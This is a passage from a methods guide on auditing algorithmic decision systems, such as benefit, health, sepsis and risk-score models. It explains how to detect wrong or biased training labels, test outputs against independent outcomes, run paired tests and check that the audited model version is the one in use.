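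High accuracy can be a sign that a model reproduces wrong labels. The best published result on RVL-CDIP is 98.8 per cent, so that model disagreed with about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. Reviewers found that 4,317 of the test labels were definitely wrong, so the model must have matched at least 3,800 of these.

Near-copies can make wrong labels harder to spot. Larson and Leach found that 35.2 per cent of the test pages had a copy or near-copy in the training data, including the same form filled in with different details. The true share is probably higher, because a check by hand showed that their search missed about one matching pair in six. If a page and its copy carry the same wrong label, a model trained on the copy will predict that label for the page, and the software won't flag the error. Benefit records pose a similar risk, since a yearly reassessment often repeats most of the previous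 year's answers. When splitting the data, an auditor should keep all of one person's records in the same part.

Larson and Leach found other shortcuts. Lawyers had stamped reference codes on most pages, and a program that used only the codes identified the category 69 per cent of the time. One leading model lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when they removed the codes. A case number that reveals which office handled a claim could provide a similar shortcut in a benefits system. Models that saw only the page images lost 16 to 28 points on documents from other sources, and changing the program that converted the scans to text changed accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Nearly 16,000 pages also contained sensitive personal data, which the team replaced with invented details before releasing its corrected version.

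### The label-swap audit

Confident learning requires several extra rounds of training, which a vendor may refuse to run. Using the vendor's finished model instead works poorly, because a model trained long enough fits even scattered mistakes and then predicts the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for wrong labels that a finished model has already fitted.

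Their test uses the gradient, which training programs calculate for each record. It lists how strongly, and in which direction, each of the model's adjustable numbers would have to move to fit that record's label better. Once the model has fitted a label, the whole gradient shrinks towards zero, but the relative sizes of its entries remain informative. The method drops the signs and divides each entry by the total:

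q = |g| / (sum of the entries of |g|)

A gradient of (0.03, −0.01, 0.06) gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). If fitting shrinks every entry a hundredfold, the result is the same.

The owner of the data calculates q for every record and averages it over all records with the same label. A correctly labelled record should resemble the average for its own label. For each record, the owner finds the other label whose average is most similar and recalculates q as if the record had that label. The fit of a record to a label y is

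m(y) = similarity of q to the average for y − highest similarity of q to any other average

The method flags the record if m is higher for the alternative label than for the recorded one.

The auditor can reproduce every flag exactly without the records or the model. With K possible labels, the owner sends 2K + 4 numbers per record, plus the size of each label's total and the number of records included in that total. For ten labels, that is 24 numbers per record, plus the totals' sizes and record counts.

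This method suits proprietary systems because it addresses two of a vendor's usual objections: that an auditor could copy the model, and that privacy law forbids sharing the records. It is also quick, taking 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images on one graphics processor. Li and colleagues tested the privacy claim by training a program to reconstruct the original images from the numbers. Its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average image of the same class. It picked the right image out of 1,000 candidates 0.67 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance, so the numbers do contain a little information about the original images. The auditor also receives each record's label, which may be sensitive.

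On two image collections with mistakes by human labellers, Li and colleagues' method caught 31 to 72 per cent of the wrong labels after the models had fitted almost all of them. Between 94 and 98 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong. On clean collections it flagged at most about 1 per cent of labels. The true error rate is therefore usually at least as high as the share of records the method flags. For example, if 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the method finds 60 of them plus three false alarms, it flags 6.3 per cent of the labels when the true error rate is 10 per cent.

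In a comparison on the same images, confident learning reported 93 per cent of the true number of errors on average, while the label-swap audit reported 74 per cent. But confident learning's flags were less precise, at 85 per cent against 94, and it took about 23 minutes of extra training. A regulator who must prove that a vendor's labels are bad should prefer the label-swap audit's more cautious figure.

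Several assumptions limit the use of the label-swap audit on decisions about people. The most important is that the vendor calculates the numbers honestly. A vendor could leave out its worst records or make up the figures, so an auditor should at least watch the calculation on the vendor's premises. The method also needs a model trained with gradients, such as a neural network, so it doesn't work on the decision trees that many lenders use.

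The evidence is also weaker for systems with only two possible labels, such as "overpaid" and "not overpaid". The gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions, so dropping the signs makes q identical for both. The relabelling step then adds nothing, and the method only tests which label's average the record resembles more. The method ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 95 per cent of the time in the image tests, which had ten or more labels, but only 72 per cent of the time in tests on text, which had two to four. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

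The label-swap audit is also worse at finding mistakes between easily confused classes. In one collection it caught 28 per cent of these mistakes and 54 per cent of the others. It compares each record with averages built from the recorded labels, so it can't be expected to find a mistake that most records of one kind share.

### Detecting errors that fall on one group

A list of suspicious records does not tell an auditor whether the mistakes harm one group more than another. Ceccon and colleagues, whose injection experiments showed how much such errors matter, also propose a way to detect them without any correct labels. They train a model on part of the data and use the rest to compare how well it ranks each group's records:

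SD = ½ × [(x_AB − x_BA) + (w_A − w_B)]

Here x_AB is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen recorded positive from group A a higher score than a randomly chosen recorded negative from group B, and x_BA is the same chance with the groups swapped. w_A and w_B are the corresponding chances within each group. Suppose x_AB is 0.92, x_BA is 0.78, w_A is 0.88 and w_B is 0.80. The separation difference, SD, is ((0.92 − 0.78) + (0.88 − 0.80)) / 2 = 0.11. A positive value means the model separates the recorded outcomes better when they come from group A, as would happen if assessors had mislabelled some of group B's true positives.

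SD rose as Ceccon and colleagues flipped more of the disadvantaged group's labels, and it stayed fairly steady when they removed members of the group or added proxy features. On the COMPAS data, though, it barely changed. They give no threshold above which an auditor should worry, so for now SD is useful only for comparing datasets. They also accept that it may be impossible to tell biased labels from a real difference between groups, since one group's outcomes may be harder to predict.

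Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) adapted confident learning to measure the size and direction of one group's errors in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. Image segmentation means marking which pixels belong to an object, such as a skin lesion, so every pixel has a label. They calculate the rate of suspected errors for each group, then the ratio between the groups' rates. To find the direction, they subtract the number of pixels that the labels wrongly leave out from the number they wrongly include.

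They tested this on 30,000 photographs of faces by shrinking the outlines on some of the women's pictures. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1 per cent with no change, 9.3 per cent when they shrank a quarter of the outlines and 15.0 per cent when they shrank half, while the men's rate stayed near 3 per cent. The direction figure correctly showed that the labels left out too much. But the signal weakened when they shrank every woman's outline, because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women.

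The ordinary check for a group gap did worse. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the accuracy gap between men and women widened from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points when measured against the correct outlines, but narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 when measured against the faulty labels. A vendor using the faulty labels would have reported progress while its system got worse.

Before Parikh and colleagues changed anything, the suspected error rate for photographs of skin lesions was 13.9 per cent on lighter skin and 27.2 per cent on darker skin. The annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder to see. Only an expert re-examining the images could tell which.

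The same calculation would work for benefit records. For each group, an auditor could count the "no need" labels flagged as possible errors, subtract the flagged "need" labels, and divide by the number of records. A large difference between groups would show which records to re-judge first.

### Tracing a decision to the records behind it

An auditor can also start from one decision and look for the training records responsible. Suppose a system refuses a woman home care because her score is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.50. The direct test is to remove some training records, retrain the model and score her again. If removing the 40 records that one assessor produced raises her score to 0.53, the system would have approved her care without those records.

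Retraining once for every record is usually impractical for a large model, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, uses them to approximate what happens when one record is left out. For a person's score s, the approximation is

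change in s ≈ (1/n) × ∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

where n is the number of training records. The term ∇ℓ is the removed record's gradient, and ∇s shows how the person's score responds to a small change in each of the model's numbers. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the average misfit to the training data grows as those numbers move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the removed record's pull on the model into an actual shift.

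A model with one adjustable number shows that this works. It gives all 100 people the same score, which is the share of them labeled as needing care. If 30 of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, the score is 0.30. If misfit is half the squared difference between score and label, H is 1 and the gradient for a record labeled 1 is 0.30 − 1, or −0.70. By the formula, removing one such record should change the score by −0.70/100, or −0.0070. The actual new score is 29/99, a change of −0.0071.

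The approximation gets worse when many records are removed at once. Adding up the formula's predictions for 20 positive records gives a predicted change of −0.14. Removing them leaves 10 positives among 80 people, which lowers the score to 0.125, a change of −0.175. This weakness matters to an auditor because inherited errors usually involve many records with the same fault.

The Hessians of neural networks cannot be inverted, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), and even the approximations that researchers use instead take a lot of computation for large models. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions, and that the estimates tend to miss the effects of groups of records.

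Randomness in training is another obstacle. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the records in random order, so two models trained on the same data give slightly different scores. This variation can hide the effect of a single record. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested a related method on a small network and found almost no correlation between predicted and actual effects in individual training runs, but a correlation of nearly 0.9 after averaging over hundreds of runs.

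For *LoRIF* (2026), researchers trained a small language model 2,550 times to measure the effect of leaving out each of 50 training examples. Estimates from an existing method, LoGRA, had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the measured effects, even after averaging over 50 runs. Such estimates can suggest which files to read, but they can't establish that a particular record caused a particular refusal.

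Many decision systems are small enough that there is no need to estimate a record's effect. A formula like Idaho's, fitted to 733 records, can be refitted 733 times on an ordinary laptop, leaving out a different record each time. For a larger model, the auditor can ask the vendor to retrain without all the records from one assessor, office or year. The vendor should repeat this several times, and also retrain without an equal number of randomly chosen records, to show how much scores change by chance. When Li and colleagues made this comparison, removing the flagged records raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average, while removing the same number at random changed it by less than 2 points either way.

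An influential record can still be correct, so the auditor has to check the influential records against their case files. If reviewers find wrong labels, correcting them is better than deleting the records, because deletion would leave the affected people out of the training data. The vendor can then retrain on the corrected labels and score past applicants again. The wrong labels harmed or favoured the applicants whose decisions change by more than chance would explain.

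## Testing the system through its inputs and outputs

Auditors usually test a system's outputs by comparing them with records of what later happened to people. This comparison can't reveal errors in the training labels if the records come from the same source as the labels, because both contain the same mistakes.

The auditor needs an outcome that is independent of the system's training data, and has to ask who recorded it and on what evidence. For a home care model trained on assessors' judgments, emergency hospital admissions would qualify because hospital staff record them without seeing the assessment, but the judgments of other assessors who follow the same instructions would not.

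An independent outcome can contain errors and still be useful. Suppose it misses a share f of the true cases and wrongly records a share g of the others, at the same rates in both groups. By the label-error formula, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − g. If f and g are both 10 per cent, a true difference of ten percentage points appears as eight. Errors that fall mostly on one group are more serious because they can create a difference or hide one.

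### The health algorithm that predicted cost

Checking scores against an independent outcome revealed the flaw in the US health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score in the top 3 per cent automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

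The researchers had the scores, the insurance claims that went into them and the patients' medical records. They did not contact the vendor until they had finished. They compared Black and White patients with the same score, using both later costs and health:

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
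| Cost in the following year, in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The vendor had trained the model to predict cost, and an auditor who checked only its cost predictions would have passed it. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

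The count of chronic conditions depends partly on access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients had less access to care, the count probably understates how ill they were, and the true difference is larger. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

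To estimate how many places this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That figure comes from a swap that used patients' actual health, which a model can only estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues tested new targets separately, by training three models on the hospital's own data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. These results are a better guide than the swap to what repairing the algorithm would achieve. People sometimes misread the swap figure as the effect of such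 a repair. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled people at random among those with similar scores.

After the study, the vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers and the vendor planned to build the change into a future version, but the 2019 paper covers only the experiment and does not show that hospitals received a corrected product.

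Audit rules adopted since then only partly cover this fault. New York City's hiring audits do not examine what a tool predicts, and the EU's requirement to state what training data are meant to measure won't apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every audit should identify who chose the system's objective, which alternatives they considered and why they thought the stand-in was adequate.

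### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic, which sells patient record software to hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. It scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63% of the time, while Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

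The two sides had defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition of sepsis "based on billing codes alone is imprecise" (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Hospitals create billing codes to get paid, so a code may not show when a patient became ill, which matters for a system meant to give early warning.

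The model's inputs were also a problem because they included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names the labels, the antibiotics and poor transfer between hospitals as possible reasons for the weak results. Nobody has separated their effects, so the case is better evidence that a vendor's own outcome can make its model look more accurate than that wrong labels caused particular errors. Results also varied widely by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the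 first version with figures from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold.

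The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. The excluded patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases. No forecast could have given much warning for patients who were already so ill on arrival, but a hospital that wants to know what share of its cases the model will catch should use the lower figure.

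Even this test did not use a fully independent outcome. According to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues also used to judge it. They counted an infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If staff overlooked an infection, both the training label and the test outcome would record "no sepsis".

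Dutta and colleagues compared the model's scores with three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits to hospitals in one health system. Of these visits, 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 met the definitions, and the model's accuracy was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. For Sepsis-3, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactic acid test, a sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they instead moved the time of the outcome forward to the doctor's first order. An auditor should ask a vendor which scores it counted and which time it used as the start of the outcome.

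### When a decision changes the outcome

A correct risk score can look wrong if it leads to help that works. Suppose a model gives each of 200 people, 100 in each of two towns, a 30 per cent chance of an emergency admission. Without help, 30 people in each town would be admitted. One town responds by sending a nurse to visit its 100 people, which halves their risk, so only 15 are admitted. An auditor who compares scores with admissions would conclude that the model exaggerates the risk in that town, and might look for label errors that don't exist.

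Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, deal with this by estimating what would have happened without the help. They combine a model of outcomes among people who received no help with a model of who receives help, and the estimate is sound if either model is correct. A simpler solution is to calculate scores for a few months without showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues did this, so the scores could not have influenced treatment. By contrast, the second version of Epic's model was already sending alerts to clinicians during Wong and colleagues' test.

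Neher and Wolfson also offer a method for auditors who may not know which groups to compare. It puts people in order of some characteristic, such as age, and compares the cumulative shares of predicted and actual outcomes at each point. If people under 40 account for 30 per cent of predicted admissions but 45 per cent of actual ones, the difference is 15 percentage points. The method shuffles the data 500 times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. It then splits the group on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a difference and repeats the search within each part. An auditor could include the assessor's office among the characteristics, and might find that the scores are too low only for older applicants assessed by one office.

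### Paired tests

A paired test needs no outcome data. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 real applications and submits each one twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, with everything else unchanged. The decision is the same in 910 pairs. In 60 pairs the system approves only the man's version, and in 30 only the woman's. If neither direction were more likely, about 45 pairs would change each way. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split:

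(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in one test out of 20, and a value of 10 or more in roughly one out of 600.

The statistic does not measure the size of the effect, because it ignores the pairs that did not change. If the auditor had submitted 100,000 pairs and found the same 60 and 30 changes, the statistic would still be 10. In the actual test, the net effect is 30 approvals per 1,000 applications, or three percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.2 to 4.8. The auditor should report this range with the total of 90 changed decisions, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the net figure.

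Many systems are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. If such a system gives different decisions on two applications that differ only in sex, that one pair proves that the decision depends on sex. The auditor needs statistics only to estimate how often changing the sex changes the decision, and whether the changes mostly favor one sex. To estimate this for real applicants, the auditor has to draw a random sample of real applications, because a pair built from an invented borderline case can prove dependence but can't show how many people it affects.

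Some systems, including many that use language models, can give different answers to the same input. The auditor then also has to submit identical applications twice to see how many decisions change by chance. If 40 of 1,000 identical pairs get different decisions, chance could also explain much of the change in the main test, and a single changed pair there doesn't prove that the difference in inputs mattered.

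A paired test is more sensitive when the auditor can see exact scores instead of only decisions. If being recorded as a woman lowers every score by 0.02, the decision changes only for women whose scores would otherwise have been less than 0.02 above the threshold. An auditor who saw only decisions might need hundreds of pairs to find one that changed, but the scores would show the difference in the first pair.

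A language model that screens job applicants may appear unbiased in an artificial test but show bias in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models CVs with names that suggested different races and sexes. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, more artificial tests, but when they added realistic details, such as information about the company and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. An auditor should therefore test with the employer's actual instructions, and repeat the test when the vendor changes models.

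Paired tests are poor at finding inherited errors when the system does not use the protected attribute. The health algorithm excluded race from its inputs, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have affected the score. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) similarly argues that experiments that change only a person's name can underestimate discrimination, because few other aspects of ethnicity are so easy to change.

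The auditor can instead vary possible proxy features, such as postcode or part-time work, one at a time. A changed decision is then harder to interpret because these features may be relevant, as part-time work is to a borrower's income. But if moving an otherwise identical applicant to another postcode reduces their hours of home care, and the policy makes no allowance for location, the auditor should re-read the training records from that postcode first.

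### Logical checks

Some outputs are wrong regardless of what later happens to the person. For example, an applicant's care budget should not fall if only their recorded need increases. To test this for Idaho's question about using the toilet, an auditor with query access could submit a real case with each of the four answers, from least to most need, and check that the budget never decreases. Testing a form with 20 such questions would take 61 queries per case, one with the original answers and three alternatives for each question, or 6,100 queries for 100 cases.

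A model trained on accurate records can fail this check. Suppose most people who needed total support lived with relatives who cared for them unpaid. Their Medicaid claims would be low, and a formula fitted to claims might assign less money to "total support" than to "assistance". The failure would then reveal that the formula used claims as a substitute for need, even if the auditor had no data on people's actual needs. The same failure could also occur because very few people in the records answered "total support", or for a legitimate reason, such as another programme taking over part of the care once a person's needs pass a certain level.

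The auditor can also check whether the system treats a blank as a zero by submitting three versions of the same case, with the number of falls entered as zero, entered as three and left blank. If the blank and the zero always get the same score while three falls get a different one, the software is probably filling in zero. The version with three falls is necessary because a model that ignores falls would give all three the same score. The auditor should then ask whether the vendor also stored blanks as zeros in the training data, since the test shows only how the system handles blanks now.

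It also helps to test changes that should have no effect. If changing the case reference number alters a decision, for example, the model may have learned which office handled past claims.

Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the labels are right. If assessors missed one in five needs at every level of need, a model trained on their assessments will still give higher scores to people with greater needs.

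### Models that imitate the system

An auditor who can't send queries may still be able to get a list of past cases with their scores. ProPublica obtained one for COMPAS through a public records request to Broward County in Florida. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used the list to train two simple models with the same inputs. One predicted the COMPAS scores, and the other predicted whether people had reoffended according to the records. Both models add up a separate contribution from each input, so the researchers could subtract each input's contribution in the outcome model from its contribution in the score model. A positive difference for an age group, for instance, means COMPAS rates that group as riskier than the recorded outcomes justify.

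The first tests of the method used systems whose workings were partly known. One was a published rule for estimating whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object and one point for each of two other signs. The imitation recovered these points exactly and gave no weight to the other inputs. Another was a score that Chicago's police assigned to people. The police had released 16 facts about each person scored and said the score used eight of them. The imitation gave weight to those eight and almost none to the rest.

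For COMPAS, the two models gave similar estimates of the effect of previous offences but different estimates of the effect of race. Compared with the recorded outcomes, the imitation overestimated risk for Black defendants and for women, and underestimated it for White defendants and for 18- and 19-year-olds. Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination against Black people. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders, the records overstate the racial difference in reoffending, and the score would exaggerate Black defendants' risk by more than this comparison shows.

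A more serious problem is that the imitation fitted COMPAS badly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. If scores were spread evenly across the scale, always guessing the average would give a typical error of about 2.9, which is only moderately worse. More complex models did no better. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) describes another imitation, which only had to separate low scores from the rest. Given one randomly chosen person with a low score and one from the rest, it ranked them correctly 83 per cent of the time.

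Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used inputs missing from ProPublica's data, and devised a test. If a missing input affects both the score and the chance of reoffending, a model that imitates the score and a model that predicts reoffending should tend to make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other systems. A shortage of records was a less likely cause of the imitation's errors, because training it on an extra 3,000 people reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

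The missing inputs weaken the finding on race. If COMPAS used a fact that is more common among Black defendants but absent from the data, the imitation would attribute its effect to race. The result justifies asking the vendor for the full list of inputs, but it cannot establish that COMPAS uses race or a proxy for it.

Tan and colleagues recommend including race and sex as inputs to the imitation model, even when the vendor says the system excludes them. If neither has any effect in a close-fitting imitation, the scores probably do not differ by race or sex among people whose other inputs are the same. The auditor can also add a shuffled copy of the race column, as *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* did, to see how much apparent effect arises by chance.

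Auditors who imitate a model can also find signs that it relies on outdated records. For loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than in later years. This difference between years was much weaker in the lender's scores than in the actual defaults. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its model.

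### Interpreting patterns in the outputs

The same pattern in a system's outputs can come from faulty training data or from something harmless, so an auditor should rule out the harmless explanation before accusing a vendor of using bad records.

| Pattern in the outputs | Data fault it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At the same score, one group has worse independent outcomes | One-sided label errors, or a stand-in target | The group received less effective help after the system scored it |
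| Scores predict the vendor's outcome well but an independent outcome badly | A stand-in target, or label errors that continue in newer records | The independent outcome covers another period or measures something else |
| People in one postcode score lower than otherwise identical people elsewhere | A strict assessor, or missing records from that area | The policy allows for local differences, such as the cost of care |
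| The budget falls as recorded need rises | A stand-in target, or too few records of severe need | Another programme pays for people with the greatest needs |
| A blank gets the same score as a zero | Default values in the training data | Staff leave the field blank only when the answer is zero |
| Scores are much higher for groups that investigators checked more often in the past | Uninvestigated people labelled as negative | Investigators had good evidence that the risk was higher |
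| Scores miss a recent change in outcomes | Outdated records | The change is temporary, and the vendor keeps scores stable on purpose |

The auditor can often test a vendor's innocent explanation directly. For example, if the vendor attributes a postcode's low budgets to cheaper care, the auditor can compare care prices there with prices elsewhere.

### When race or sex is unknown

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, and many lenders and insurers don't record their customers' race. In most US lending other than mortgages, they generally may not ask. Auditors and regulators therefore often infer race from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, calculates

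P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / total

where the total is the sum of the same product for every race. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are White, and an area contains 0.03 per cent of the country's Black population and 0.01 per cent of its White population. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 0.03) / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 67 per cent. If the two population shares were reversed, it would be 18 per cent. Auditors often then assign each person to their most likely race.

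Wrong assignments mix the groups together. With only two groups, and errors unrelated to the decision, the measured gap is

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a and b are the shares of people assigned to each group who really belong to it. If these are 74 and 86 per cent, a true gap of ten points appears as six.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the method on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. They used a version that also considers first names. It assigned 81 per cent of voters correctly, but classed nearly a third of Black voters as White. The researchers gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium that insurers quoted a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The table shows how much more each group paid than White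 voters, in dollars a month:

| Group | Stated race | Inferred race, mixing effect only | Inferred race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

For the middle column, the researchers gave everyone the average premium for their stated race and then grouped them by inferred race. Mixing the groups alone shrank every gap, as the formula predicts. With actual premiums, the Asian and Hispanic gaps were still too small, but the Black–White gap was larger than the true one. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, it was still too large, at $3.26 compared with a true gap of $2.55.

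The likely reason is that the method and the insurers both use people's addresses. A White person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be classed as Black, and if premiums there are high, that person's premium widens the measured gap. A Black person in a mostly White area with low premiums may be classed as White, which also widens the gap. Errors were larger in ZIP codes whose racial make-up differed more from the state's, and they were still related to premiums after the researchers accounted for local income, poverty and unemployment.

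The effect may be smaller elsewhere. In these data, premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, so location mattered more than it would in a system that also considered each driver's record. But an auditor who infers race can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one, and a vendor can't assume that it's smaller.

Xin and colleagues favour having a trusted third party link decisions to people's stated race, so that the insurer never sees the race data. They also describe calculating the full range of gaps consistent with the uncertain race assignments, much as Gerchick and colleagues did for job applicants of unknown race or sex. An auditor who is allowed to contact applicants can also ask a random sample for their race and check whether people assigned the wrong race get different decisions from the rest of their true group. If 500 people answer and the method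 assigns race as accurately as it did in North Carolina, about 93 will have been assigned the wrong race, which is enough to detect a large distortion but not a small one.

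## Making sure the audited system is the one in use

An audit can accurately describe the system the auditor tested but not the one that decides people's cases. This happens when the vendor updates the model after the test, or when auditors receive different answers from those the public receives, whether by design or by accident. Some safeguards against both problems require very few resources.

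### Recording the version and date

Audit results go out of date quickly when a decision system runs on a language model rented from another company. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked commercial language models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By the following September, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used.

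The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it identical prompts. The extra money it offered founders from elite universities had fallen from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros, and an advantage for French names had disappeared. A difference this large across the nine measured effects would occur by chance about once in 200 tests, although no single effect passed the strictest test. The cause is unknown, partly because the 2025 records show which model Facchini requested but not which one produced the responses.

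A replacement model can also shift a bias to an outcome the old test doesn't measure. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities 30,435 euros more than the others, and its successor gave them only 9,403 euros more. But the gap between the two groups in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have reported an improvement.

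Deployers may get little warning when a provider retires or replaces a model. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases that could be checked, they gave three months' notice although their policy promised six. In October 2026 Google began answering requests for one Gemini model with its successor. It announced the change in a changelog but not in the responses. New York City's hiring law accepts an audit for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

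An auditor should record the exact model version, the date, the decision threshold, the settings and any instructions given to a language model. The deployer should log which version produced each decision. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the logged version changes or the provider announces a replacement.

A fixed version name isn't enough. According to OpenAI's documentation, changes to its infrastructure can alter the output of an unchanged model. The auditor can check for such changes by resubmitting the same test cases every month. If a change affects 2 per cent of decisions, 150 randomly chosen cases have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that comes out differently. If a system's answers vary by chance, the auditor has to allow for that, as in a paired test. The risk is lower for a deployer that runs the model on its own computers, because it decides when the model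 changes.

### Comparing test answers with issued decisions

The next safeguard is to take a random sample of decisions people received before the vendor knew about the audit, resubmit the inputs and compare the answers. The records should come from the deployer or the people who received the decisions. As with the monthly check, 150 cases will probably be enough to detect a difference that affects 2 per cent of answers.

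A mismatch can have causes other than deception. The vendor may have updated the model in the meantime, a caseworker may have overridden the score, or someone may have corrected the file. The auditor should ask what caused each mismatch and check whether the mismatches favour one group.

Auditors of real systems have often avoided the problem by analyzing only scores the systems had already issued, as the studies of the health algorithm and COMPAS did.

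Auditors also need to check interfaces built for researchers. Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, cites researchers who found that TikTok's research interface left out some videos available on its website and greatly understated how much users engaged with other videos.

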